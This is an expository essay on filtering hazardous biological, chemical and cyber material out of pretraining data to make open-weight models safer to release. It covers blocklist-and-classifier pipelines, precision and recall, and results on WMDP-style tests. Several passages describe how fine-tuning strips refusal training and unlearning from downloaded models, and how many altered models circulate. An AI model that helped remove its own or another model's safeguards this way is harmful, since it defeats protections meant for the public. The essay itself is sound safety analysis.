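# Filtering hazardous data before training as evidence that an open-weight AI model is safe to release

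## What a claim about removed training data is meant to show

Pretraining data filtering is the removal of chosen material from a dataset before an AI model is trained on it. As a safety measure, some developers remove documents that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computers, on the theory that a model cannot pass on what it never learned. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because most other safeguards stop working once the model is on someone else's machine. A filtering claim is a developer's statement that it removed hazardous material from a model's training data. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made one in October 2026 about the hacking data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

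### Open weights

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights or parameters, and training consists of adjusting them. Most people use a model through an app or other software that sends requests to the developer's servers, which run the model, so they never have a copy of the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer gives out the file of weights itself.

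The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, points out that most open-weight models are not open source in the usual sense, since the developers keep back the training code and data. Someone who downloads a model gets its weights but not the text it was trained on, so they cannot look through that text to see what the developer left out.

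Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese as of September 2026, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Some need specialised hardware, while others fit on a personal device. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cyber capabilities by four to seven months.

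An open-weight release also can't be undone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers, then restored the old version after people outside the company found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face could take the file down, which would deter casual users, but anyone who already had a copy could keep running it or post it elsewhere. A developer of open weights therefore has to make its safety case before release, and that case has to cover whatever others do with the model afterwards.

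### Where the knowledge comes from

Developers train a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, often trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. Mid-training, also called annealing, is a shorter stage with a larger share of high-quality and specialised text. Post-training then tunes the model's behaviour by training it on examples of good answers, or by rewarding outputs that people like or that pass an automated check. The model also learns to decline some requests during post-training.

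Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models learn most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. This is the reason for filtering early, and also a reason to ask which training stages a filtering claim covers. Mid-training is short, but specialised scientific text is the kind of data developers add then, and filtering the pretraining corpus helps little if the mid-training data reintroduces the removed subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed public study of filtering against biological hazards, filtered both the 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and the 50 billion tokens of mid-training text.

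### Why the usual safeguards come off

A hosted model has several layers of safeguards. A filter screens the user's request. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it because of its post-training. Another filter screens the answer, and the company can watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. None of these layers is perfect, but an attacker has to get past all of them, and the company can repair each one when it fails.

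Most of these safeguards no longer apply once a user downloads the model. The filters are separate programs that the user can choose not to run, and the developer has no account to close. The model's trained refusal is part of the weights, but the user can remove it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose.

Fine-tuning can easily undo safeguards added in post-training. One explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues quote from earlier work by Jain and colleagues, is that fine-tuning seldom changes a model's underlying capabilities and instead adds a thin "wrapper" over them, which a little more fine-tuning removes. This explanation fits refusal training and mostly fits machine unlearning, a family of post-training methods that try to suppress a model's knowledge of a subject instead of its willingness to discuss it. Casper and colleagues report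 that attackers have consistently undone the best of both within dozens of fine-tuning steps, each a small update of the weights. Some methods aim for tamper resistance, meaning that they should make a safeguard hard to undo by modifying the model. Their inventors often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, but when other researchers attack them, the best hold for several hundred steps.

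An attacker may not need hazardous data to weaken a safeguard. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text can do it by accident, and adapting the model to one's own data is a main reason to want open weights.

People also remove safeguards from models outside laboratories. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that were explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with safeguards removed appeared after its release, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* These counts don't measure how many people use the altered models for harm, and I would guess many users are just tired of being refused.

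The case for filtering starts from this weakness. EleutherAI, the non-profit lab that led the *Deep Ignorance* study, argues in a blog post that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is not much help to a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses a question. Someone who strips the refusals from an ordinary model can use the knowledge the model already had. If the model lacks that knowledge, they also have to find it and put it in.

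The argument is about knowledge and does not extend to everything a developer might want to prevent. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise technical facts, which a model can get only from a small share of its training documents, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness or eagerness to comply, which require no particular facts.

### Five links

A filtering claim is a statement about a dataset, and the conclusion people want from it is about harm in the world. To get from one to the other, all of the following have to be true:

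1. The developer removed the hazardous material.
2. The model therefore lacks the dangerous capability.
3. The lack survives when people modify the model or supply it with outside information.
4. The lack lowers the real risk of releasing the model.
5. Outsiders can confirm all this.

Each link can fail while the others hold. A pretraining corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents in many languages, and whether a document is hazardous often depends on context, so any filter used for the removal will miss some hazardous documents and discard some that should be kept.

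Even if the filter catches all the hazardous data, the model might still acquire the capability, because language models can sometimes combine scattered, harmless information into something that no single document contained. Casper and colleagues list whether dangerous capabilities can arise this way in practice as an open question. They also have doubts about how well filtering can work where harmful and useful skills are closely linked, as in attacking and defending computer systems.

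A real gap in a model's knowledge may also be easy to fill. An attacker can fine-tune the model on the missing subject or paste a scientific paper into the prompt.

Even if nobody can restore the knowledge that filtering kept out of a model, its absence may do little for safety. The effect depends on who the attackers are and what other resources they have, neither of which the developer controls. If another model already gives the same help, removing that help from this one changes little. Bengio and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. They warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

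Finally, all of this could be true of a model without anyone outside the company being able to know it. When EleutherAI published its study in 2025, some developers had reported filtering training data for safety, but none had described the method, the amount of data removed or a precise measure of the effect.

Developers should test whether the finished model has the hazardous capability, but a test on the day of release cannot easily distinguish a model that never learned a subject from one that learned it and had it suppressed, because both score badly. Their scores diverge later, when somebody starts fine-tuning them. A filtering record's value beyond the test score, if it has any, is mainly as a reason to expect the low score to last.

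### Measuring what a model does not know

A good public exam on how to build a weapon would itself be a hazard, so researchers test for weapons knowledge with proxy evaluations, which measure harmless knowledge or skills that they expect to correlate with the dangerous kind. The best known is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public multiple-choice test with sections on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

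The biology section, WMDP-Bio, has about 1,200 four-option questions. Subject experts wrote them to cover topics close to biological weapons work without revealing any of that work. One asks which viral vector (a virus adapted to carry genes into cells) works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapy student might well need to know. WMDP also includes 24,453 documents on the proxy subjects, representing the forget domain (the subject a model is meant not to learn), and a larger set of general biology papers, representing part of the retain domain (everything the model is meant to keep).

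With four options, blind guessing gets 25% on average, so 25% and not zero is the score of a model that knows nothing. A simple calculation helps in reading the scores above it. If a model knows the answer to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

A score of 50% then corresponds to knowing only a third of the answers. Over 1,200 questions, the standard deviation of a pure guesser's score is about 1.25 percentage points, so a score of 26% or 27% is hard to tell from guessing.

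The formula assumes that models guess evenly among the options, but they don't have to. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. By the formula, a model that did this would appear to have learned 28% of the material, even though the strategy requires no biology. To address this, the researchers removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version of 1,076 questions that never shows the options together and instead measures separately how probable each answer is as a continuation of the question.

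Even a chance-level score of 25% on WMDP-Bio is evidence only about a model's factual recall. The benchmark does not test whether a model can plan an experiment, read a photograph of a gel or use software tools, and O'Brien and colleagues state that it does not directly measure biological risk capabilities.

A low score can also mean that the model is weak in general. To rule this out, researchers compare the filtered model with one trained in the same way on the unfiltered corpus. O'Brien and colleagues gave all their models 6.9 billion parameters, the same architecture and the same training settings. Filtering leaves less text, so they trained the filtered models on some of it twice to bring every model to 550 billion tokens. They can therefore attribute a difference in WMDP-Bio scores to the filter. Tests on unrelated subjects show whether the filter also lowered performance in other areas.

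How informative the comparison is depends on how much hazardous material the unfiltered model has learned. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs until it reached 50% on the public version of WMDP-Bio, so a filter could lower that score by at most about 25 points before it reached chance. The comparison also requires training a second model, which is feasible at 6.9 billion parameters. But a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a company seems unlikely to pay for a second one to measure a filter.

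The same pairs of models give the clearest reason to care what was in the training data. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, and can often find or estimate how much compute was used to train it. These figures are a rough guide to a model's general capability but a poor guide to its knowledge of a particular hazard. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models match in size and number of training tokens, but differ in their knowledge of the biology that WMDP-Bio covers. Compute has also become a less reliable guide because of distillation. Bengio and colleagues describe the spread of this technique, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, giving it many of the larger one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Two models with similar specifications can therefore pose quite different risks, and telling them apart requires testing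 them for the hazard in question or finding out what they were trained on.

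## How hazardous text is found and removed

A pretraining corpus is too large for people to read, so developers use software to sort it. The corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered had about 410 million documents, which would take one person almost 800 years to read at one a minute without stopping. Developers still have to decide what counts as hazardous, usually by giving the software examples, and how strong a suspicion justifies removing a document.

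### Keywords first, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter in two stages. The first uses little compute per document and checks every document, while the second uses more and checks fewer than a tenth of them.

The stage that needs little compute is a blocklist, a list of suspicious terms. To make it, the researchers took 15,231 of the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set and had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. The model then confirmed that each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. The researchers also cut terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. One is "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola. Others, such as "bioinformatics" and "memory b cells", also appear in much harmless research.

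A document that contains fewer than two of the terms stays in the corpus with no further check, as 91.58% of the pretraining documents did. The rest go to the second stage, a classifier based on ModernBERT-Large, a small language model better suited to sorting text than writing it. The researchers trained the classifier on 198,184 labelled documents: papers on the proxy subjects, general biology papers, and web pages that Llama had labelled. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same facts can also appear in a lecture or an exam, so the researchers had a smaller Llama model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and trained the classifier on those too.

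The classifier splits a long document into chunks and gives each a score between 0 and 1. If any chunk scores above a threshold, the whole document is removed. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105, so an estimated 2% chance that a chunk is hazardous is enough to remove the document. This setting removed 4.96% of the mid-training documents. Raising the threshold to 0.5, with nothing else changed, lowered the share to 2.02%.

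The researchers' main experiments compare two filters. The strong filter uses only the blocklist and removes every document with two blocklist terms, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of mid-training documents. The weak filter treats the pretraining corpus the same way but uses the classifier in mid-training. There the researchers replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the model would still be trained on about as much science.

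The whole pipeline added 0.83% to the compute for training the model, even with the classifier running on both corpora. About half of the added compute went to rewriting papers as lectures, exams and articles. The share may be smaller for larger models, because they take more compute to train on each document while the filter takes the same amount to run.

### Precision, recall and rare documents

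A hazardous document that a filter misses is a false negative, and a harmless one that it removes is a false positive. Two measures describe how often these errors happen:

- Recall is the share of the hazardous documents that the filter removes.
- Precision is the share of the removed documents that are hazardous.

Hazardous documents are rare, so most of the text a filter removes can be harmless even when its error rates are low. Suppose 0.1% of a corpus of 100 million documents, or 100,000, are hazardous, and a filter has 95% recall and wrongly removes 1% of harmless documents. It catches 95,000 hazardous documents and misses 5,000, but it also removes 999,000 of the 99.9 million harmless ones. Its precision, the share of removed documents that are hazardous, is 95,000 out of 1,094,000, or just under 9%.

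Overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure of this filter because only 0.1% of the documents are hazardous. The filter classifies 99% of documents correctly, but a filter that removed nothing would get 99.9% right.

Suppose the developer adds a second stage to review the removed documents. It correctly clears 90% of the harmless ones and wrongly clears 5% of the hazardous ones. The harmless documents lost fall from 999,000 to about 100,000, but the hazardous documents left in the corpus rise from 5,000 to 9,750. The second stage can restore harmless text but can't catch anything the first stage missed. That is a reason to set the second stage's threshold for removal very low, as O'Brien and colleagues did. They write that they deliberately erred towards removing too much.

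On labelled documents, the blocklist had a recall of about 98%. Its precision was 58% on one test set and 44% on another. These figures aren't error rates for the corpus because of how the test sets were built. The second set is the first plus web pages that Llama had labelled, all of which the blocklist had already flagged. Every harmless page among them therefore counts as a false positive, and that alone accounts for the lower precision. Neither set could include a hazardous web page that the blocklist had missed, so the 98% is the recall on scientific papers like those that supplied the terms, and on machine-written versions of such papers.

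The same labels give a rough estimate of precision on real web text. Llama classified about 8,500 (11%) of the roughly 75,000 flagged pages as being on the proxy subjects. If those pages were typical of what the strong filter removed from the pretraining corpus, and Llama classified them correctly, around 30 million of the 35 million removed documents were harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure error rates on the corpus itself, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work, but they read some of the documents the weak filter removed from the mid-training data. These included a news story about oil prices that mentions the Omicron variant, a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering. Both the blocklist and the classifier had flagged all three.

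Precision is fairly easy to estimate by reading removed documents, but recall is much harder because reviewers must look for hazardous documents among those the filter kept. These missed documents are the error that matters most for safety. In the invented example, about one kept document in 20,000 is hazardous, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain an average of only 0.5 hazardous documents. A developer could save effort by reading the documents that scored just below the threshold, but would miss any hazardous ones that the classifier scored near zero.

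### A filter that passed its test and failed on the corpus

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tried to remove information about CBRN weapons. It compares six ways of classifying documents. The one that took the least compute searched for names from a list of hazardous things. Another used two language models, one of which had already been trained on hazardous text, and treated a document as probably hazardous if that model predicted it much better than the other did. The two most accurate methods used a written set of rules about harmful content. One put the rules in a prompt to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, and the other fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples.

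The researchers had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they generated some. For harmless documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. For hazardous ones, a version of it without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP. The researchers scored each classifier by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

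The F1 score equals 1 for a perfect classifier and is low if either precision or recall is low. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers scanned it with the small model. They also tried a two-step filter that used the small model and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, much as O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist and then a classifier. The researchers then trained language models from scratch on the filtered data. Filtering with the small model alone lowered a model's score on hazardous questions, but the two-step filter raised it slightly, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done best in the test.

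Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents, and that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt. The test was also easy, because its documents were all answers to exam questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was classifying text it had written.

Even when the test documents are realistic, a high F1 score can be misleading if hazardous text is more common in the test set than in the corpus. Suppose half of a test set is hazardous and a classifier has 94% precision and 94% recall on it, for an F1 of 0.94. This classifier wrongly flags 6% of harmless documents. On a corpus that is 0.1% hazardous, about 1.5% of the documents it flagged would be hazardous.

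The researchers read samples of the real documents they had flagged, and these matched what they wanted to remove. That is good evidence of precision, but it doesn't show how much the filter missed. The best evidence that their final filter caught a useful amount, though indirect, is that the models they trained on the filtered data did worse on hazardous questions.

### Filtering single tokens

Both of these pipelines keep or discard whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead and treated biology as the closest subject the models should retain.

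Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which measures how badly it predicts each token from the ones before it. Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering medical tokens. In loss masking, the token stays in the text but training ignores the loss on it, so the model isn't trained to predict the token but still uses it as context for later ones. In removal, the researchers also replace the token with a blank marker, so the model can't use it as context either. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about medical words from reading them. Removal avoids that risk but leaves gaps in the text.

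Labelled documents are fairly easy to find or generate, but labels for individual tokens are not. To get them, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They took an existing autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B and had Claude models describe its features and pick out about 600 related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, repeating this until no more qualified. This way the label can cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter", not just its last word.

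Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers labelled a sample and trained a classifier on it that needs far less. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security. Its F1 score on web text was 0.894. Their document classifier scored 0.941, but classifying documents is a different task from classifying tokens, so comparing the scores can't tell us which filter works better.

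Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters on corpora from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens. When token filtering and document filtering worsened a model's predictions of medical text by the same amount, token filtering worsened its predictions of biology text less.

Filtering whole documents removes harmless text and still misses some of the text it targets. In one corpus, a document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical, so removing the documents also discards the other half. More than three quarters of all documents contained at least one medical token, so a document filter has to leave many of these fragments in place or remove most of the corpus. Models learn from such fragments, as OpenAI's GPT-2 did when it picked up some basic French from English web pages that quoted a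 little of it.

Nobody has shown that this works as well for weapons. An existing model's features may not be specific enough to identify a narrow, dangerous subject. That may not be a serious obstacle, since token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse. The overlap between harmful and useful knowledge is a harder problem, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right there.

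### What a few missed documents can do

Missing even 5% of the hazardous documents could matter, because small experiments suggest that a model can learn a subject from a small fraction of the documents about it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model of 64 million parameters on simple stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the subject to be filtered out. Because they knew the language of every story, they could control what share of the Spanish ones slipped through. Even a small share made the model much better at predicting Spanish.

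Rathi and Radford found something similar when they deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels. The first few extra errors made filtering much less effective, and each further error had less effect. If this holds for weapons knowledge, raising recall from 95% to 99% could make filtering much more effective. Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn something, so a filter that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for a larger successor.

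A developer can raise recall by lowering the filter's threshold and accepting more false positives. When Rathi and Radford removed a larger share of tokens, their larger models came closer to the ideal of having no medical knowledge while keeping all other knowledge, because they could still learn the retain domain (the knowledge meant to be kept) from the remaining text. But heavier filtering also made the models somewhat worse at everything.

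Shilov and colleagues propose a method that depends less on finding every hazardous document. They reserve a small part of the network for the forget domain, let documents labeled hazardous change only that part, and set its weights to zero after training. Unlabeled hazardous documents also change mostly the reserved part, so zeroing it removes some of what the model learned from them. In a test on Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain, the method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

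Even a filter that removed all hazardous text would leave harmless text from which the model might piece together hazardous knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) argue in *DETER* that any rule for choosing data, however refined, is only a proxy for what the model will learn from the remaining data.

### What a filtering record has to state

To judge a filter, a reader needs to know its target, method, threshold, share removed, error rates and the training stages it covered.

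A filter's target needs to be specified because "harmful" can mean almost anything. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a language model called Beam, lists filtering for harmful content as a safety measure. The details it gives cover personal data and "not safe for work" content, and it leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future. It doesn't mention weapons or give a threshold, an error rate or the share of data removed. A filter for a named subject also needs clear boundaries. Rathi and Radford's medical filter covers virology and immunology but not epidemiology or psychiatry, mostly because of the topics in the exams they used for testing.

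A record should also state whether the filter and the test share a source, because a shared source can make the filter look better than it is. O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from WMDP papers, a set that includes papers used to write WMDP's test questions. The filter therefore probably works best on the facts that the test covers. If WMDP's developers overlooked a hazard, both the filter and the test could miss it.

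A filter's threshold is hard to interpret without knowing how the filter scores documents. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.939 and O'Brien and colleagues at 0.0105, but their classifiers use different scales, so the difference in thresholds does not show that one filter was stricter. Glarou and Jaggi, instead of setting a fixed score, removed documents starting with the most medical until they had cut 20% of the corpus.

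The share removed is easier to compare, as long as the developer gives the unit. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues counted documents. The two shares can differ a lot because a scientific paper is much longer than most web pages. A filter may also remove a large share because it is imprecise rather than thorough. Filtering the same pretraining corpus for the same target, O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.42% of documents with the blocklist alone and 0.94% with the classifier at a threshold of 0.5.

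Error rates are of little use unless the developer also reports whether the test documents came from the corpus or were synthetic, how many were hazardous, who labelled them and what languages they were in. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English text, and one of its apparent false positives was a set of English-to-French translation exercises that mentioned drought monitoring. Developers train most leading models on many languages, so they should report recall for each of the main ones.

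The record of filtering should list every training stage the filter covered and when filtering began. Rathi and Radford found that starting 40% of the way through pretraining made filtering about ten times less effective. The record should give separate figures for mid-training because its data is so different. In the study by O'Brien and colleagues, academic papers made up 23% of the mid-training tokens and most of the documents the filters removed at that stage. The filters also flagged some question-and-answer exercises in the mid-training data, including one that asked for a summary of an article about deadly viruses. Developers use similar exercises in post-training, so the record should cover that data as well.

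A developer can publish all of this without the removed text, which would give attackers a ready-made collection of hazardous documents. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but kept the removed documents private. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) took the same precaution with protein sequences.

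## What filtered models no longer know

If a filter works, the model should do worse on the removed subject and about as well on everything else. O'Brien and colleagues measured both effects with their matched 6.9-billion-parameter models. On the 868 multiple-choice questions they kept from WMDP-Bio, the unfiltered model scored 43%, the strongly filtered model 35% and the weakly filtered model 34%. On the 1,076 fill-in questions, which never show the options together, the same models scored 36%, 24% and 27%. Chance is 25% on both versions, so filtering removed about half of the score above chance on the multiple-choice questions and nearly all of it on the fill-in questions.

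### Why the full test misleads

Models can use shortcuts to score even higher on the full WMDP-Bio test than the 46% they would get by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger open-weight models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. If each had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on only about 20.

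On those 405 questions, which the researchers discarded, the unfiltered model scored 73%, the weak-filter model 57% and the strong-filter model 49%. A filtered model can get about half of them right after losing much of its biology knowledge, so including them would make it look more knowledgeable than it is. But filtering also lowered the scores on these questions by 17 to 24 points, which suggests that the unfiltered model used some biology to answer them and that discarding them removes some real evidence along with the shortcuts.

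The 1,076 fill-in questions make guessing harder still, because the model can't compare the options. The filtered models score about chance on these questions but 9 or 10 points above chance on the 868 multiple-choice questions. One explanation is that much of this remaining advantage comes from skill at taking tests. Another is that the fill-in version is too hard to detect partial knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, scores 72% on the full test but only 46% on the fill-in questions. The unfiltered model in the study scored only 11 points above chance on the fill-in questions, so filtering had little room to lower the score.

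Filtering might also lower scores by removing exam-style text, which gives the model less practice with the format. The researchers checked this by fine-tuning the unfiltered and weak-filter models on about 99,000 multiple-choice exercises, after removing any that their blocklist flagged. Both models gained about 2 points on the 868 questions, and the gap of about 10 points between them remained, so lack of practice doesn't explain the lower score.

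The difference between the two filters is less certain. With 868 questions, the standard error of a score near 35% is about 1.6 points, which is larger than the gap between the strong-filter and weak-filter models.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Applied to the unfiltered model, it did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the fill-in questions. The two safeguards therefore seem about equally effective before anyone modifies the models.

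### Side effects on other subjects

The weak filter barely changed the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics. The unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weak-filter model 44.8% and the strong-filter model 43.2%. On two tests of everyday reasoning, PIQA and HellaSwag, each filter changed the score by less than a point.

The weak-filter model scored 7 points higher than the unfiltered baseline on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Most of that gain is probably noise, because the baseline scores 52% instead of 47% in a separate comparison in the same paper, which shrinks the gain to about 2 points.

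These losses are small for a filter that removed more than 8% of the documents. O'Brien and colleagues write in their blog post that this surprised them, and that they now think removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

Broad exams are poor at detecting damage close to the filtered subject because most of their questions are about something else. The researchers therefore also scored the models on high-school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap heavily with WMDP-Bio. The paper charts the biology scores without listing them, and its finding of no apparent net loss refers to subjects outside biology. A vaccine researcher would care most about virology, and the filter is designed to remove much of that subject.

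### What Anthropic's 33% means

Chen and colleagues report that filtering cut a model's performance on harmful CBRN questions by 33%. The model's accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. To get the larger figure, they first subtract the 25% that a guesser would score:

relative score = (accuracy with filtering − 25%) / (accuracy without filtering − 25%)

= (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

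The filtered model lost about 33% of the unfiltered model's score above chance. This percentage is sensitive to small errors because the unfiltered model itself scored close to chance. The researchers give a margin of ±0.4 points on each accuracy score. If those margins are independent standard errors, the 33% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The drop is very unlikely to be random error, but its relative size is uncertain.

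If the models guessed at random on questions they couldn't answer, the unfiltered model could answer about 12% of the questions and the filtered one about 8%. The experiment shows that filtering can weaken a model's slight knowledge of these subjects, but not how it would affect a model that could answer most of the questions.

The same calculation puts the two studies on one scale:

| Study and test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Above-chance score lost |
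|---|---:|---:|---:|
| O'Brien and colleagues, multiple choice, weak filter | 43.0% | 34.0% | 50% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, multiple choice, strong filter | 43.0% | 35.4% | 42% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, fill-in, weak filter | 36.3% | 26.8% | 84% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, fill-in, strong filter | 36.3% | 24.4% | All |
| Chen and colleagues, multiple choice | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |

The rows aren't a fair comparison of the filters, because the models, corpora and questions all differ. Chen and colleagues' filter also had a wider target, which included radiological and nuclear weapons. WMDP has no section on either, so the 33% is not evidence about them.

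The Anthropic researchers checked five harmless abilities. For general knowledge, mathematics, and natural science (which combined chemistry and biology questions from MMLU), they compared scores with and without filtering. For prose and code, they used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. At the threshold they chose, none of the five abilities declined significantly. The mathematics results were noisy; filtering helped at some thresholds and hurt at others. Filtering too aggressively mainly hurt natural science, as expected, because its subjects are closest to the hazardous material being removed.

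### A 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size, using medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. Their headline result is that filtering tokens caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in a model of 1.8 billion parameters. The number comes from a comparison of losses:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their loss on medical text against the compute used to train them. With both axes on logarithmic scales, the relationship is close to a straight line.
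2. Measure the filtered model's loss on the same text.
3. Read off the line how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach that loss.
4. Divide the filtered model's compute by that amount.

A slowdown of 7,000 means the filtered model predicts medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. This figure is for the version of token filtering that replaces medical tokens with blanks. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30.

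These ratios look dramatic partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a slowdown of *S* multiplies the loss by *S* to the power 0.05. A 7,000-fold slowdown then multiplies the loss by 1.56, and a 30-fold slowdown multiplies it by 1.19. The first loss is only about 30% higher than the second, although the slowdown is more than 200 times as large.

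The 7,000 figure also appears to be an extrapolation beyond the range that the researchers measured. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and the compute for models trained in this way grows roughly with the square of their size, so the largest used less than 1,000 times as much compute as the smallest. An unfiltered model with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any they describe training for this comparison.

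Loss may also overstate how well token filtering works, because the method directly prevents the model from being trained to predict medical words. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on medical exams. The filtered models scored around chance on two of them, one based on Indian entrance exams and the other on the US medical licensing exam. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on science and other subjects, except that token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

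In another test, the models answered common health questions in their own words, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. Token filtering made the answers at least ten times less correct, while document filtering had a milder effect. Readers often couldn't easily tell from the answers that the filtered models lacked the relevant knowledge. One answer called bone cysts "a type of bacteria", and others were fluent but false. Such errors could harm a patient, even if similar errors about weapons might frustrate an attacker.

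A developer might want a filtered model to decline questions about the removed subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused held-out health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtering method can therefore affect how well later safety training works, even when both filters target the same subject.

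Glarou and Jaggi provide a partial check on the scaling result. They trained models with between 113 million and 1 billion parameters, with and without filtering, and measured "task loss", which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer. Document filtering raised medical task loss by 1.39 in the smallest model and 1.27 in the largest, with no upward trend in between. Token filtering raised it by 2.39 in the smallest and 3.04 in the largest, but the researchers filtered more tokens for the largest model, which may explain much of the increase.

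A steady gap in loss can still mean a growing compute slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute as models grow. The claim that "filtering gets more effective with scale" therefore needs careful reading. In Rathi and Radford's results, filtered models improve at medicine as they grow, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. The risk of release depends on how much knowledge a model has, and a larger filtered model may have more than a smaller filtered one even if it is further behind its unfiltered counterpart.

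Glarou and Jaggi also found that filtering harmed performance in a neighbouring subject. Both kinds of filtering raised task loss in biology by roughly a quarter to a third as much as in medicine, while general tests changed much less. A filter aimed at biological weapons could do similar damage to related legitimate science, although the extent would depend on which material the developer chose to remove.

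### From small models to frontier ones

None of these experiments compares a filtered and an unfiltered version of a leading model. O'Brien and colleagues ran all their pretraining under a compute contract worth $476,000, far less than a leading model costs. Chen and colleagues describe their model only as medium-sized.

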